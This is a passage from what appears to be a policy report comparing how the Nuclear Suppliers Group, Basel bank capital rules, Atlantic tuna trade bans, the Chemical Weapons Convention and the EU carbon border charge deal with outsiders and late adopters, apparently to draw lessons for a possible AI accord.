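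This pressure worked slowly and sometimes backfired. China joined the NPT in 1992 but turned down an invitation to join the NSG, which it regarded as a cartel of industrial countries. It required safeguards on what it sold, but not on all of a buyer's plants. In 1992 it cancelled a research reactor for Iran after the United States intervened. Then the United States sold fighter aircraft to Taiwan, and China responded by announcing that it would sell Iran a much larger power reactor. Hu explains that China's leaders would have found it hard to justify following rules made by Western powers while those powers denied it advanced technology.

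The members could also influence outside suppliers through the conditions for admission. A candidate had to belong to the NPT, be an actual or potential supplier, and have effective export controls. China met the first two conditions in 1994, but its general export control list included no nuclear material except heavy water. Before it joined in 2004, it would have had to show much better controls. Hibbs notes that the United States also gave some prospective members side payments to bring their policies into line.

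Gheorghe lists India, Iran, Israel, Libya, North Korea and Pakistan as the remaining outsiders that could sell sensitive technology by 2014. Members treated purchases from them as black-market deals, and few countries would risk the attention. This deters buyers that care about their relations with the members, but it did not deter North Korea or Iran.

### Old contracts and the exception for India

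The full-scope rule of 1992 let members honour existing contracts, although they were expected to make these comply with it as soon as possible. Without this allowance, some exporters might not have accepted the rule. But nobody had the authority to decide which contracts were old enough to qualify.

Russia used the allowance first. It planned to sell power reactors to India, which had not accepted full-scope safeguards, and said that a 1988 agreement covered them. The United States asked for evidence that the agreement had included a commercial contract. Russia provided none and went ahead. In 2001 it supplied fuel for two other Indian reactors, this time citing a safety exception. Almost all other members thought that these sales broke the guidelines. Russia suspended the fuel supply in 2004 and resumed it in 2006 with little opposition.

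China then did much the same with Pakistan. Before joining the group, it had sold Pakistan two reactors at Chashma. In 2004 it told the other members that it would keep supplying fuel for those reactors, but did not mention plans to sell more. In 2010 it announced two more at the same site and claimed that an earlier agreement covered them. The United States has formally contested the claim, and China has never shown the group a contract. By 2017 the members as a whole were no longer actively pursuing the matter, and China was building further reactors near Karachi. The other members could not stop these sales, although China's membership gave them a right to object that they would not have had if it had stayed outside the group.

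In September 2008 the members made a much larger exception, for India, whose nuclear test in 1974 had led to the group's creation. The United States wanted to sell reactors to India and saw it as a counterweight to China. It first considered asking the group to set criteria for India to meet. Instead, together with France and Russia, which also hoped to sell reactors there, it insisted on an unconditional exception for India alone. Several members had reservations but gave way under American pressure, and the group agreed by consensus. India can now import nuclear equipment from members without opening all its plants to inspectors.

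The exception probably did not cause China's later sales to Pakistan, though the timing suggests that it encouraged them. Pakistani officials had said in 2006 that China intended to supply more reactors and would wait to announce them until the American deal with India was approved. The exception may have made the sales easier to defend, since the United States could hardly present full-scope safeguards as a universal rule.

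India has also sought full membership, and the United States began to support this publicly in 2011. The large suppliers argue that the group cannot stay effective in the long run unless it includes every country that has nuclear weapons and sensitive technology. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few others reply that admitting India would reward a country that has refused to join the NPT. The members also have less to offer India in return for new commitments, because it already has the access to imports that usually makes admission worth seeking.

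Decisions need consensus, so any one member can keep a candidate out. China began insisting that India first join the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons, which India will not do. Members also worried that India, once admitted, would keep Pakistan out. In 2016 Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat and former chairman of the group, got India to agree in principle not to block Pakistan, but China still refused to admit India. By the end of 2017 the group had 48 members and was no closer to a decision.

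Gheorghe expects the group to weaken as rivalry grows between the United States, China and Russia. The main example is Saudi Arabia, which bought a research reactor from Argentina in 2015 and then invited offers for power reactors from several countries. If the United States and Russia insist on strict conditions, China could offer easier ones, and the others might then relax theirs to win the contract. These suppliers are all members, so the danger is competition inside the group rather than leakage to countries outside it. Hibbs found officials in member governments less alarmed. Most were confident that no member would knowingly sell to a weapons programme, though some worried that competition would weaken standards for nuclear security.

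Hibbs also expected that the need for consensus would stop any one member from rewriting the rules in the short term, but thought that suppliers who took over leadership from the United States might try to change them later. In 2025 Stewart still described the group as the main way exporting countries coordinate their nuclear sales.

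## Countries that adopt the Basel bank rules late

Banks can move business abroad more easily than chemical companies. In Britain before the financial crisis, foreign banks' branches replaced about a third of the lending that regulated banks cut when their capital requirements rose. The comparable figure for CFC production was about 2%. But the main banking studies measure what happens when one country's rules are stricter than another's, and none isolates the effect of adopting a Basel standard late. The best-documented effect of late adoption is that other countries postpone the standard too.

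### What a capital requirement costs

Suppose a bank makes a fully weighted loan of £100 million. If its capital requirement is 8%, shareholders must provide at least £8 million, and depositors and other creditors can provide the other £92 million. If shareholders expect to earn 12% a year and creditors 4%, the bank pays £4.64 million a year for the money it lends. With a requirement of 11%, it pays £4.88 million. It can charge the borrower the extra £240,000, accept a lower profit or turn the loan down.

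The real increase is probably smaller. A bank with more capital is safer, so its shareholders may accept a lower return. If they accepted 10.5% instead of 12%, the extra cost would be about £75,000. Berg and colleagues explain that some extra cost remains, although the simplest theory of corporate finance predicts none, because companies can deduct interest but not dividends from their taxable profits, and because deposit insurance keeps deposits cheap. Selling new shares is also expensive. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) cites evidence that a bank's share price tends to fall when it announces a share sale, apparently because investors suspect that the bank knows something they don't.

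A bank that doesn't want to raise capital can lend less. Under an 11% requirement, its £8 million of capital supports only about £73 million of loans. Another lender may then make the loans the bank gives up.

The borrower could go to a foreign bank whose home country requires only 8% capital. That bank may already have a branch nearby. A branch is legally part of its parent, so it generally follows the capital rules of the parent's home country, even when it lends in a country with stricter ones.

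Alternatively, the original bank could keep the customer and make the loan through an office in another country. It gains most by using a subsidiary, which is a separate company with its own capital and answers to the regulator where it is based. A foreign branch helps less because the bank's home requirement still covers it. The home regulator can remove the subsidiary's advantage by applying its requirement to the whole banking group.

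The borrower could also avoid banks by borrowing from an investment fund or selling bonds. Bank capital rules don't apply to these lenders, so lending can escape the rules without leaving the country. But a small firm would find this hard, because a lender needs to know the firm well and monitor it. Aiyar and colleagues therefore expected foreign banks' local branches to be the most important substitute for regulated banks.

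### How much lending moved in Britain

Britain was a good place to test this. From 1998 to 2007 its regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), set a separate minimum capital ratio for each British-owned bank and each subsidiary of a foreign bank. The minimums ranged from 8% to 23% and averaged about 11%. The FSA did not set requirements for foreign banks' branches, whose home countries typically required 8%.

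Aiyar and colleagues used confidential data on 104 regulated banks and 173 foreign branches. The FSA's reviews focused on how a bank was organised and how it reported, and changes in loan losses did not predict changes in requirements. This makes it easier to separate the effect of higher requirements on lending from the effect of bad loans. They also controlled for demand, using employment in the industries each bank lent to.

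When the FSA raised a bank's requirement by one percentage point, the bank's lending growth fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 points over about a year. Banks adjusted mainly by changing their assets, and the study found no significant change in how much capital they held. For each 1% that regulated banks cut their lending because of the higher requirements, foreign branches lending to the same industries increased theirs by about 3%.

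The branches were much smaller than the regulated banks, so their 3% increase in lending replaced only about a third of what the regulated banks' 1% cut removed. An average branch lent £630 million, and 3% of that is about £19 million, or £3.3 billion for all 173 branches. An average regulated bank lent £9.5 billion, and 1% of that is £95 million, or £9.9 billion for all 104 banks. The study's six versions of the estimate imply leakage rates from about 30% to 36%.

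Total leakage could have been higher, since the study did not count loans made from abroad or money firms raised by selling bonds. But London has unusually many branches of foreign banks, so the leakage rate may be lower in other countries. The study also covered only lending to businesses outside finance. Fifteen banks made over 99% of loans to households, which suggests that mortgage borrowers had few foreign lenders to choose from.

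Some borrowers may not have had to switch banks. Several foreign banking groups had both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain. In preliminary work, Aiyar and colleagues found that these groups moved loans from the subsidiary to the branch when the FSA raised the subsidiary's capital requirement, and that this shift was larger than the shift between unrelated banks.

The British result is good evidence that bank lending can leak on a large scale. Lending moved because Britain required more capital than the Basel minimum of 8%, not because other countries ignored Basel. Most of the branches' home countries applied the minimum.

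### Where multinational banks book their loans

Large companies often borrow from a syndicate, a group of banks that each provide part of the loan. A multinational bank can usually choose which of its offices provides its part. Demirgüç-Kunt, Horváth and Huizinga (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Loan Location Decisions by Multinational Banks*, studied 214,230 such contributions by 42 banking groups between 1999 and 2014. For each one, they compared the country the bank chose with the other countries where it had an office. Within each comparison, the borrower and the bank are the same, so differences between borrowers or banks cannot explain the result.

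Banks tended to avoid countries with strict capital rules. If a country's rules were stricter by one standard deviation, a measure of how much countries vary, the odds that a bank would choose an office there were 20.7% lower. That would cut an average office's chance of being chosen from about 18% to 15%. The effect was stronger for banks with little capital and for loans to risky borrowers, where regulators would have most wanted the strict rules to apply. It was also stronger for borrowers with a credit rating, probably because a distant office can assess them without local knowledge.

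These percentages describe choices between offices, so they aren't leakage rates. A rough upper limit on leakage is the share of cross-border syndicated loans that banks made through subsidiaries in countries with looser capital rules than the banks' home countries. That share peaked at about 8% in 2000, and it includes some loans that banks would have made there anyway.

Banks favoured looser countries from 1999 to 2006, before the financial crisis, but not from 2007 to 2014, and for three of those later years they favoured stricter ones. National rules had not become more alike. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues attribute the change mainly to banks holding more capital, so strict requirements constrained them less. The number of supervisors in banks' home countries had also risen by an average of 43%, and arbitrage fell more where their number grew more. The link with supervisor numbers is less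 secure, because it largely disappears when the analysis allows for lasting differences between the countries where banks book loans.

More supervisors could plausibly have helped. A home regulator can remove much of the gain from using a foreign subsidiary by applying its capital rule to the whole banking group, but it needs enough staff to check the group's business around the world. In 2012 only five of the nine home countries with data had such a rule, and by 2016 all ten had one.

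Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tracked the growth of banks' financial claims, such as loans and bonds, from 26 home countries on borrowers in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. Claims grew by an average of 2.89% a year. Growth was 1.05 percentage points higher when capital rules in the banks' home country were one standard deviation stricter, and 0.77 points lower when rules in the borrowers' country were stricter by the same amount. If rules were one standard deviation stricter at home and one standard deviation looser in the borrowers' country, $100 billion of claims would therefore grow by about $1.8 billion a year more.

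Loose rules did not attract much money on their own. They attracted more where the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well. A poor country with weak courts could not expect to become a banking centre just by letting banks hold less capital.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence of leakage. Its data list each loan under the bank's home country, wherever the bank made it, so they do not show which country's capital rule applied. Houston and colleagues also did not measure how much lending banks gave up at home, which they would need, along with the increase abroad, to calculate a leakage rate. They tried several methods to rule out other explanations, including the possibility that countries changed their rules in response to bank flows, but acknowledged that this problem is hard to eliminate.

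### Strict rules and late rules

All three studies measure how strict bank rules are. The two international studies use an index built from World Bank surveys of regulators. The index partly reflects whether a country's minimum capital requirement follows the Basel risk weights, so late adopters may score lower, but a country can also score low for reasons unrelated to timing. The British study compares requirements above the Basel minimum with requirements at the minimum.

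A country that adopts a rule late probably attracts less business than one whose rule is permanently looser by the same amount. A bank has little reason to open a subsidiary to exploit a gap that will close in two years. It might still book new loans at an office it already has, since it can do that quickly and reverse it later. But if a government keeps postponing a rule, banks may start to treat the delay as permanent.

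The closest evidence of leakage to countries outside an agreement comes from cooperation agreements between bank supervisors. Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, cited by Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues, found that banks tend to shift lending and risk to subsidiaries in countries these agreements leave out. However, the agreements concern joint supervision of banks rather than adoption of a capital standard.

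### How one delay leads to others

A government may postpone a rule because it fears its banks will lose business, even if they would not have. Such delays can weaken an agreement more than leakage does. Suppose three equally large countries agree to rules that will each remove £30 billion of risky lending. If one country delays and one-third of the lending removed by the other two moves to its banks, the total reduction falls from £90 billion to £40 billion. If the other two then delay as well, there is no reduction until one of the three adopts the rules.

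The final part of Basel III, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017 and banks call the "endgame", has partly followed this pattern. It mainly limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own risk models. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of loans, which come to £50 billion of risk-weighted assets under its own models and £100 billion under the standard method. Once the new floor applies in full, the bank must count at least 72.5% of the standard figure, or £72.5 billion. With required capital set at 8% of risk-weighted assets, its requirement rises from £4 billion to £5.8 billion. The package also contains new rules for the trading book, the securities that a bank holds to buy and sell.

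Countries were due to adopt the whole Basel III package by 1 January 2023. Most of the dates below come from Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2026), which summarises a panel of regulators and bankers held that March.

| | Main rules | Trading-book rules |
|---|---|---|
| Japan (large banks) | March 2024 | March 2024 |
| Switzerland | By 2025 | 2025 |
| European Union | January 2025, with a gradual floor | Planned for 2027 |
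| United Kingdom | Planned for January 2027 | Planned for January 2027, but banks may keep their existing models until January 2028 |
| United States | Not final by 1 December 2026 | Not final by 1 December 2026 |

American regulators proposed their version of the Basel rules in July 2023. It would have raised the amount of highest-quality capital that large and complex banks need by 16%, according to *Basel III endgame* (Tran, 2025). The banks complained that it went further than the Basel standard, and the regulators considered halving the average increase. After President Trump took office, Michelle Bowman, who was more sympathetic to the banks, replaced Michael Barr as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision.

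On 19 March 2026 the regulators issued new proposals and withdrew the 2023 version. Simpson Thacher's memo *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) calls the package their second full attempt. It sets one method of measuring risk for the largest banks and revises the standard method for the rest, according to EY's *US Basel III Proposal*. It also changes the extra capital requirement for banks whose failure would threaten the global financial system. The Federal Reserve was still preparing the final rules on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Bowman said finishing them would help banks plan their capital.

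Britain intended to start applying the rules in January 2025, but that month its regulator moved the date to 2027, citing uncertainty about what the United States would do. The regulator published its final rules a year later, with a further delay for banks' trading-book models. A regulator on the Eurofi panel said this further delay kept open the option of matching the American rules. Britain still plans to apply the floor in full by 2030, as it first intended, so the later start shortens the transition.

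The European Union applied most of the package by its own deadline but has postponed the trading-book rules twice. The European Commission wanted to keep European banks on equal terms with American and British ones. It was studying the new American proposals and said it was ready to act if differences in the rules put European banks at a disadvantage.

Canada had already put the package into its rules, but it has indefinitely postponed planned increases in the floor. Its regulator cited slow progress in other countries and the economic uncertainty caused by tariffs.

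These official reasons are fairly strong evidence that delay spreads from country to country, especially the British decision on models, where a regulator linked the date directly to the American rules. Waiting can also be sensible, because a bank that trades in both London and New York would rather not build a system for British rules and then rebuild it when the American rules appear.

Supporters of postponing the EU's trading-book rules may also have used the American delay as an excuse. Tran reports that they hoped the extra time would let them change the rules so that banks would not need more capital overall. They would presumably have wanted this whatever the United States did. Japan and Switzerland went ahead anyway, so a delay in the largest financial market does not force everyone else to delay too.

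### Why some countries delay more than others

In *The Power of Delay*, Mitchell (2021) looked to how countries finance their economies to explain when they adopt the Basel rules. Where firms borrow mainly from banks rather than raising money in bond and share markets, so much of the economy depends on banks that the government has to worry about their health even if they never lobby it. Using data on when the Basel Committee's members adopted each part of Basel III between 2011 and 2019, Mitchell found that countries that rely on banks adopted the parts that suited their banks sooner and the unfavourable parts later.

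Several governments may also delay at about the same time because each is protecting its own banks, without copying the others. This explanation fits the EU's gradual floor well, since an industry speaker on the Eurofi panel put banks' share of financing in the European economy at 75%. It does not fit the American delay, because the United States relies much more on markets than Europe does. The long fight over the 2023 proposal looks more like ordinary lobbying, and a regulator on the panel said that lobbying by large international banks often causes differences between countries. Mitchell's study measures when countries adopted rules and does not track any lending that moved as a result.

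### Are the fears about competitiveness justified?

In 2024 President Macron of France argued that Europe could not be the only economic area in the world to apply the Basel rules. Berg and colleagues reply that the EU has softened the final package for its own banks. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that full Basel rules would raise EU banks' minimum capital by 18.5% by 2028. With the EU's changes, the increase would be 6.4% to 8.4%.

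Each side's position on the floor reflected what it expected the rule to cost its banks. European negotiators wanted the floor at 60–65% of the standard figure, and the Americans wanted 90–100%. A high floor would have cost American banks little, because American law already limited how much they could gain from using their own models. European banks relied on these models more, particularly for mortgages. Berg and colleagues argue that competition between American and European banks would become more equal if the United States abandoned the final package, because American banks currently face tougher rules.

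European bankers cite different figures. One on the Eurofi panel said EU banks hold high-quality capital worth about 16% of their risk-weighted assets, against 13% for American banks. These figures measure the capital banks hold, which is usually more than regulators require. In mid-2024 the average requirement was 10.2% for the largest European banks and 11.0% for the largest American ones. The gap in actual capital is also unclear among the banks that compete most directly. Tran gives 14.3% for Europe's largest banks, while Citigroup had 13.6% and JPMorgan Chase 15.7%.

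Officials also disagree about whether the EU follows the standard. Berg and colleagues report that at the end of 2024 the Basel Committee still graded the EU "materially non-compliant" on risk-based capital, its worst grade for any member. A public representative on the Eurofi panel said that the committee's latest report confirmed compliance. The two statements may refer to different things, since a country can have rules in force that do not fully match the standard.

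Berg and colleagues make a strong case that capital rules are not the main handicap for large European banks. They accept that European rules are very complicated and expensive to follow, but they cite a review in which most studies found that better-capitalised banks lend no less, and perhaps slightly more. This is compatible with the British evidence, because a bank that already has plenty of capital can keep lending in a downturn, while one that suddenly has to meet a higher requirement may lend less.

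Part of the comparison has since changed. Berg and colleagues counted the United States as stricter than Basel partly because it had an extra limit on bank borrowing, which ignores how risky a bank's assets are. In November 2025 American regulators relaxed this limit, saying that it discouraged low-risk business such as trading government bonds (Federal Reserve, *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards*, 2025). The change reduced the capital that the largest banking groups need by less than 2%, though the cut for their main bank subsidiaries was 28%, the ABA Banking Journal reported. Because the reduction for whole groups was small, most of the argument still holds. Berg and colleagues also predicted that any American loosening would bring calls for the same in Europe, even if European banks were at no disadvantage.

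### The 1987 accord and the pressure on Japan

In the 1980s the United States and Britain used access to their markets to solve a similar problem. American regulators had raised capital requirements after the Latin American debt crisis, and American banks complained that foreign competitors held less capital. Most of the world's largest banks were then Japanese, and they held little capital by American standards.

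In January 1987 the American regulators and the Bank of England jointly proposed a standard for measuring and requiring bank capital. New York and London were the world's leading centres of international banking. If the two countries applied the standard to foreign banks that wanted to open or buy businesses there, a Japanese bank could avoid it only by giving up much of its international growth. Two members were probably enough to pass the tipping point described earlier for trade bans, because outsiders needed access to those two markets in particular.

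Japan and the Basel Committee's other members then negotiated a wider agreement. The committee published a proposal in December 1987 and the final accord in July 1988. Japan won an important concession that let its banks count as capital 45% of the unrealised gains on their shares, which had risen greatly in value. That capital shrank when the Japanese stock market collapsed in the early 1990s.

The threat of losing access to London and New York probably sped up the agreement, but there was little resistance to overcome. Aiyar and colleagues note that the committee set its capital minimums close to what banks already held, so that they could comply without raising much more. Japan was also already a member of the committee. A standard that was expensive to meet would be a harder test of such a threat.

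### Conditions for foreign banks

A host country can set conditions for foreign banks without a new international agreement. Since 1991 a foreign bank has needed the Federal Reserve's approval to open a branch in the United States, and the Federal Reserve normally must find that the bank's home regulator supervises the whole group. The Basel Committee's minimum standards of 1992 also allow a host country to restrict or refuse a bank whose home supervision is inadequate. Both sets of rules followed the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had hidden fraud by spreading its business across several countries.

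These conditions concern the quality of supervision, so a well-supervised bank with a lower capital requirement can still enter. A host country that wants its own capital rule to apply can require foreign banks to operate through a local subsidiary. Since 2016 the Federal Reserve has required foreign banks with large American subsidiaries to place those subsidiaries under an American holding company that meets American capital rules. The banks' American branches stay outside the holding company. An AI accord could similarly set conditions for companies that want to sell services in member countries.

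If the FSA had insisted on subsidiaries, it could have set requirements for the 173 branches in the British study. Some of the banks would probably have left, and others might have lent from abroad instead. Separate subsidiaries also prevent a group from moving capital where it is needed. Speakers on the Eurofi panel complained that this happens even within the EU, where national rules trap capital and liquidity in individual countries.

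*On a tight leash* (2015), a Bank of England working paper, gives the host country another reason to prefer subsidiaries. When a home regulator raises a bank's capital requirement, the parent can quickly cut lending at a foreign branch, but a subsidiary's own board has to approve a cut. A country that depends on foreign branches may therefore lose credit when a regulator abroad raises requirements.

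### Reciprocity in the countercyclical buffer

Regulators have also agreed to enforce one another's rules in one part of Basel III, the countercyclical buffer. This is an extra capital requirement, normally between 0% and 2.5%, that a country can raise during a lending boom and reduce in a downturn. Each country sets the rate for loans to private borrowers on its territory. Other countries' regulators then apply that rate to their own banks' loans there.

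Suppose Britain sets its buffer at 2% and Germany at zero. A German bank's only assets are £100 billion of risk-weighted loans to private borrowers, £30 billion of them in Britain and the rest in Germany. Its overall buffer is the average of the two rates weighted by where it lends, which is 30% of 2%, or 0.6%. It therefore needs an extra £600 million of capital, the same as a British bank would need for £30 billion of loans in Britain.

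If the German bank takes over £1 billion of loans from a British competitor, its buffer requirement rises by £20 million and the competitor's falls by the same amount. Without reciprocity, the German bank would need no extra buffer for these loans and could charge the borrowers less.

Reciprocity prevents an increase in the buffer from giving foreign banks a new advantage, but it does not remove one they already have. If the British bank's ordinary requirement is 11% and the German bank's is 8%, a 2% buffer raises them to 13% and 10%, leaving the gap at three percentage points. Reciprocity is compulsory only up to 2.5%, so a country that sets a higher rate has to rely on other regulators to follow it voluntarily. The buffer does not apply to investment funds or bond buyers at any rate.

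Reciprocity would not have stopped the leakage in Britain before the crisis either. The FSA set a different capital requirement for each bank, based partly on how well the bank was run, so foreign regulators had no common rate to apply to their own banks' British loans.

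## Trade measures in fishing, chemical weapons and carbon rules

Members of other agreements have also used trade to pressure outsiders. In 1996 the commission that manages Atlantic tuna began banning imports from countries whose flags boats flew to avoid its quotas. By 2003 the fleet of large tuna boats under such flags had shrunk by more than 80%. There is much less evidence that the trade limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention led countries to join, though they gave American industry a reason to support the treaty. The European Union's border charge on carbon is too new to judge.

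### Atlantic tuna and flags of convenience

The country whose flag a fishing boat flies is mainly responsible for regulating it on the high seas. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) set catch limits, but countries outside it had no duty to enforce them. An owner could escape a quota by registering the boat in a country that supervised its fleet loosely (a "flag of convenience"), while keeping the same boat, crew and customers. *Fishing under Flags of Convenience* (DeSombre, 2005) reports that fishery organisations first tried to persuade these countries to join, with little success.

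The fish were easier to control than the boats, because most bluefin tuna went to one ICCAT member, Japan. Hosch (2016), in *Trade Measures to Combat IUU Fishing*, explains that from the early 1990s members required each shipment to carry a document validated by the boat's flag state. The documents did little to improve catch statistics, but they showed which outside countries' boats were catching the fish. Customs officers could use the same documents to turn shipments away, as the United States instructed its officers to do in a rule in the Federal Register (1997).

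ICCAT recommended bans against eight outside countries between 1996 and 2003. The membership column comes partly from ICCAT's *Report for biennial period, 2024-25* (2025).

| | Imports banned | ICCAT membership |
|---|---|---|
| Panama | Bluefin (1996) | Joined 1998 |
| Honduras | Bluefin (1996), swordfish (1999), bigeye (2000) | Joined 2001 |
| Belize | Bluefin (1996), swordfish (1999), bigeye (2000) | Joined 2005 |
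| St Vincent and the Grenadines | Bigeye (2000) | Member by 2024 |
| Sierra Leone | Bluefin, swordfish and bigeye (2002–03) | Member by 2024 |
| Cambodia | Bigeye (2000) | Not a member in 2024 |
| Bolivia | Bigeye (2002) | Not a member in 2024 |
| Georgia | Bigeye (2002–03) | Not a member in 2024 |

ICCAT also acted against one of its own members, Equatorial Guinea, which had caught bluefin when its limit was zero.

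These countries lost little by complying, because they earned little from the boats beyond registration fees. The fish and the profits went elsewhere. Honduras cancelled the registration of every international fishing vessel that ICCAT had complained about, and Belize removed hundreds of boats from its register. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, attributes Honduras's decision partly to the import bans.

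Recorded tuna imports from Bolivia fell by 99.7% in the year after its ban. Exports from Belize and Honduras took about six years to end, partly because the EU did not start applying the bans until 1998 and the bigeye bans came even later. The American bans cannot have had much effect. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Final Rule to Implement Trade Restrictive Measures* (2004) notes that the banned countries sold little tuna or swordfish to the United States, and that Belize had sold none before its ban.

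### How far boats changed flag

In 1999 about 248 large longliners, which catch tuna on lines many kilometres long, were fishing under flags of convenience. By 2003 about 30 were left. Hosch reports that the trade bans were one of the main causes, along with programmes in Japan and Taiwan to reduce their fleets.

Many of the boats probably kept fishing under another flag. Most belonged to Taiwanese owners, and world tuna imports from Taiwan rose by 21% between 2002 and 2004, from $687 million to $834 million. Hosch suggests that owners were re-registering their boats in Taiwan. This was still progress for ICCAT, because Taiwan cooperated with it.

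Other owners moved their ships to new flags of convenience. Lloyd's Register, a database of ships, listed 402 large fishing vessels under Belize's flag in 1999 and 241 in 2005. Over those years Cambodia's total rose from 6 to 47 and Georgia's from 29 to 60. These figures cover all large fishing vessels, so the tuna fleet could still have collapsed. *Catching On?*, a review of trade measures in fisheries, found some evidence that sanctions had persuaded countries to join or cooperate. But it could not determine whether illegal fishing had fallen overall or had moved to other flags and ports.

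ICCAT banned imports country by country, so its bans always lagged behind boats that changed flags. In 2002 and 2003 it therefore added lists of individual vessels. Members were to refuse tuna from any boat over 24 metres long that was not on the approved list, whatever flag it flew. Some owners then avoided the length limit. In 2003 the American commissioner to ICCAT told Congress that Taiwanese companies had built a fleet of boats just under 24 metres.

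### Bluefin and toothfish

By the late 2000s the larger problem in the bluefin fishery was cheating by members. Hosch cites estimates that boats from countries such as France and Italy were landing unreported bluefin equal to about twice the legal quota. In 2008 ICCAT introduced certificates that follow each legal catch from the boat to the final market. Japan began checking them closely and within one year refused more than 3,500 tonnes of Atlantic bluefin, about a sixth of its supply. Its imports fell by 89% between 2007 and 2014. Lower demand for sashimi in Japan explains some of the fall, but ICCAT's scientists found that unreported catches had dropped sharply.

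The commission for Antarctic waters has used similar certificates since 2000 for toothfish, an expensive white fish. They have been less effective at closing the market to uncertified fish, because no single buyer dominates it as Japan does for bluefin. The United States is the largest buyer, but ports in Thailand and elsewhere have regularly accepted toothfish without certificates. Certified toothfish sells for 20–30% more, so a poacher loses only about a fifth of the price by selling without a certificate, whereas uncertified Mediterranean bluefin reportedly lost 85% of its value. Illegal toothfish catches fell from about 39% of the total in 2000/01 to about 6% in 2014, but patrols and arrests at sea account for some of that drop.

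### Trade limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. It divides chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with different rules for trade with non-parties. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, describe the rules:

- Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, which have few other uses. Parties may not supply them to non-parties at all.
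- Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, a mustard gas ingredient that textile firms use in dyeing. For the first three years parties could sell them to a non-party with a certificate of their final use. Since 29 April 2000 they may neither sell them to non-parties nor buy from them.
- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene for plastics. Parties may still sell these to a non-party if it certifies that it will use them only for permitted purposes and will not pass them on.

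The bans are therefore strictest where they stop the least trade, so an outside country with a large chemical industry could still buy most of what it needed.

The United States is the best-documented case of trade limits affecting a government's decision on whether to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. If it had stayed out, the bans would have applied to American companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main lobby group, warned that this could put $600 million a year in sales at risk, according to the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Industry strongly supports CWC*. That was about 1% of the $60 billion in annual exports that Fred Webber, the association's president, cited in a letter quoted in *Business backs the CWC*.

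The chemical industry had at first worried that inspectors would learn its trade secrets. *Industry, business support CWC* reports that Webber told senators the industry had then helped write the inspection rules and repeatedly tested them. Even opponents agreed that staying out of the convention would restrict exports. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* accepted this but suggested that the industry's real motive might be to sell dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran.

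The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The $600 million figure came from people campaigning for ratification, and senators also had security reasons for their votes. Still, the trade limits gave the companies that would be inspected a reason to lobby for the treaty.

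An effect on other countries is harder to find. The United States was the 75th country to ratify. StrategyPage's *NBC Weapons* (1999) counted 126 ratifications in November 1999, five months before the Schedule 2 ban, and the Congressional Research Service counted 145 in April 2002. The average pace fell from about 20 a year between the US ratification and November 1999 to about 8 a year after that. Some slowdown was likely anyway, because the keenest countries usually join first, and others may have hurried to join just before the ban. But the totals show no sign of a rush after it took effect.

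Rautenbach and Kumar, who work for the OPCW, the organisation that implements the treaty, write that the trade measures helped to promote universal membership, but they give no evidence. Zanders analysed the treaty's promise of free trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes and concluded that this promise may be the only reason many developing countries without serious military rivals joined, but that it had no influence in other situations.

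The countries that stayed out longest fit this pattern. As of 1999, Iraq, Libya and Syria had refused to sign. Libya joined in 2004 after giving up its weapons programmes, Iraq in 2009 under a new government, and Syria in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. According to the OPCW, only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. For the first three, security has been a much larger concern than the supply of textile chemicals.

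The limits also depend on records that often disagree. The exporting and importing parties may report different amounts of a chemical because they treat mixtures differently or because a shipment leaves in one year and arrives in the next. Until 2008 the parties had no common definition of "import" and "export".

### Carbon and the European border charge

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had no trade measures. Barrett reports that fear of leakage was one reason the United States stayed out. Canada and Japan, also worried about leakage, would then ratify only with generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb. So expected leakage weakened the treaty before its limits took effect. The EU had twice offered to do more if other rich countries did the same, first with a carbon tax in 1992 and then with a 15% emissions cut before Kyoto, but they refused.

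The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism instead charges importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity for the carbon dioxide emitted in producing them. The charge matches the price of the allowances that European factories need for each tonne they emit. The EU still gives its own factories many allowances free, so it reduces the charge accordingly. Both the free allowances and the reduction are due to end by 2034.

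Suppose a company imports 1,000 tonnes of steel in 2026 whose production released 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the EU's benchmark, an efficient European producer might receive 1,400 free allowances for the same output, less the 2.5% withdrawn that year, leaving 1,365. The importer pays for the remaining 635 tonnes. At €80 a tonne, the bill is €50,800, or about €51 per tonne of steel. If the foreign producer has already paid a carbon price of €10 a tonne at home, or €20,000, the bill falls to €30,800. In 2034, with no free allowances and the same carbon prices, the bill after that deduction would be €140,000.

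The emissions figure is the hardest part to establish. Barrett points out that identical products from the same country can have very different emissions, depending for example on how the factory's electricity was generated. The EU sets default values for producers that do not supply reliable data. A foreign company could also send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which would reduce its bill without reducing its emissions.

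At the end of 2025, the EU's law had no rebate for exporters, so European steelmakers could still lose business in Asia to firms that paid no carbon price.

From October 2023 until the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. The charge has applied to goods imported since 1 January 2026, but under rules adopted in 2025, the EU will only start selling the required certificates in February 2027. The effect on leakage will therefore take years to measure.

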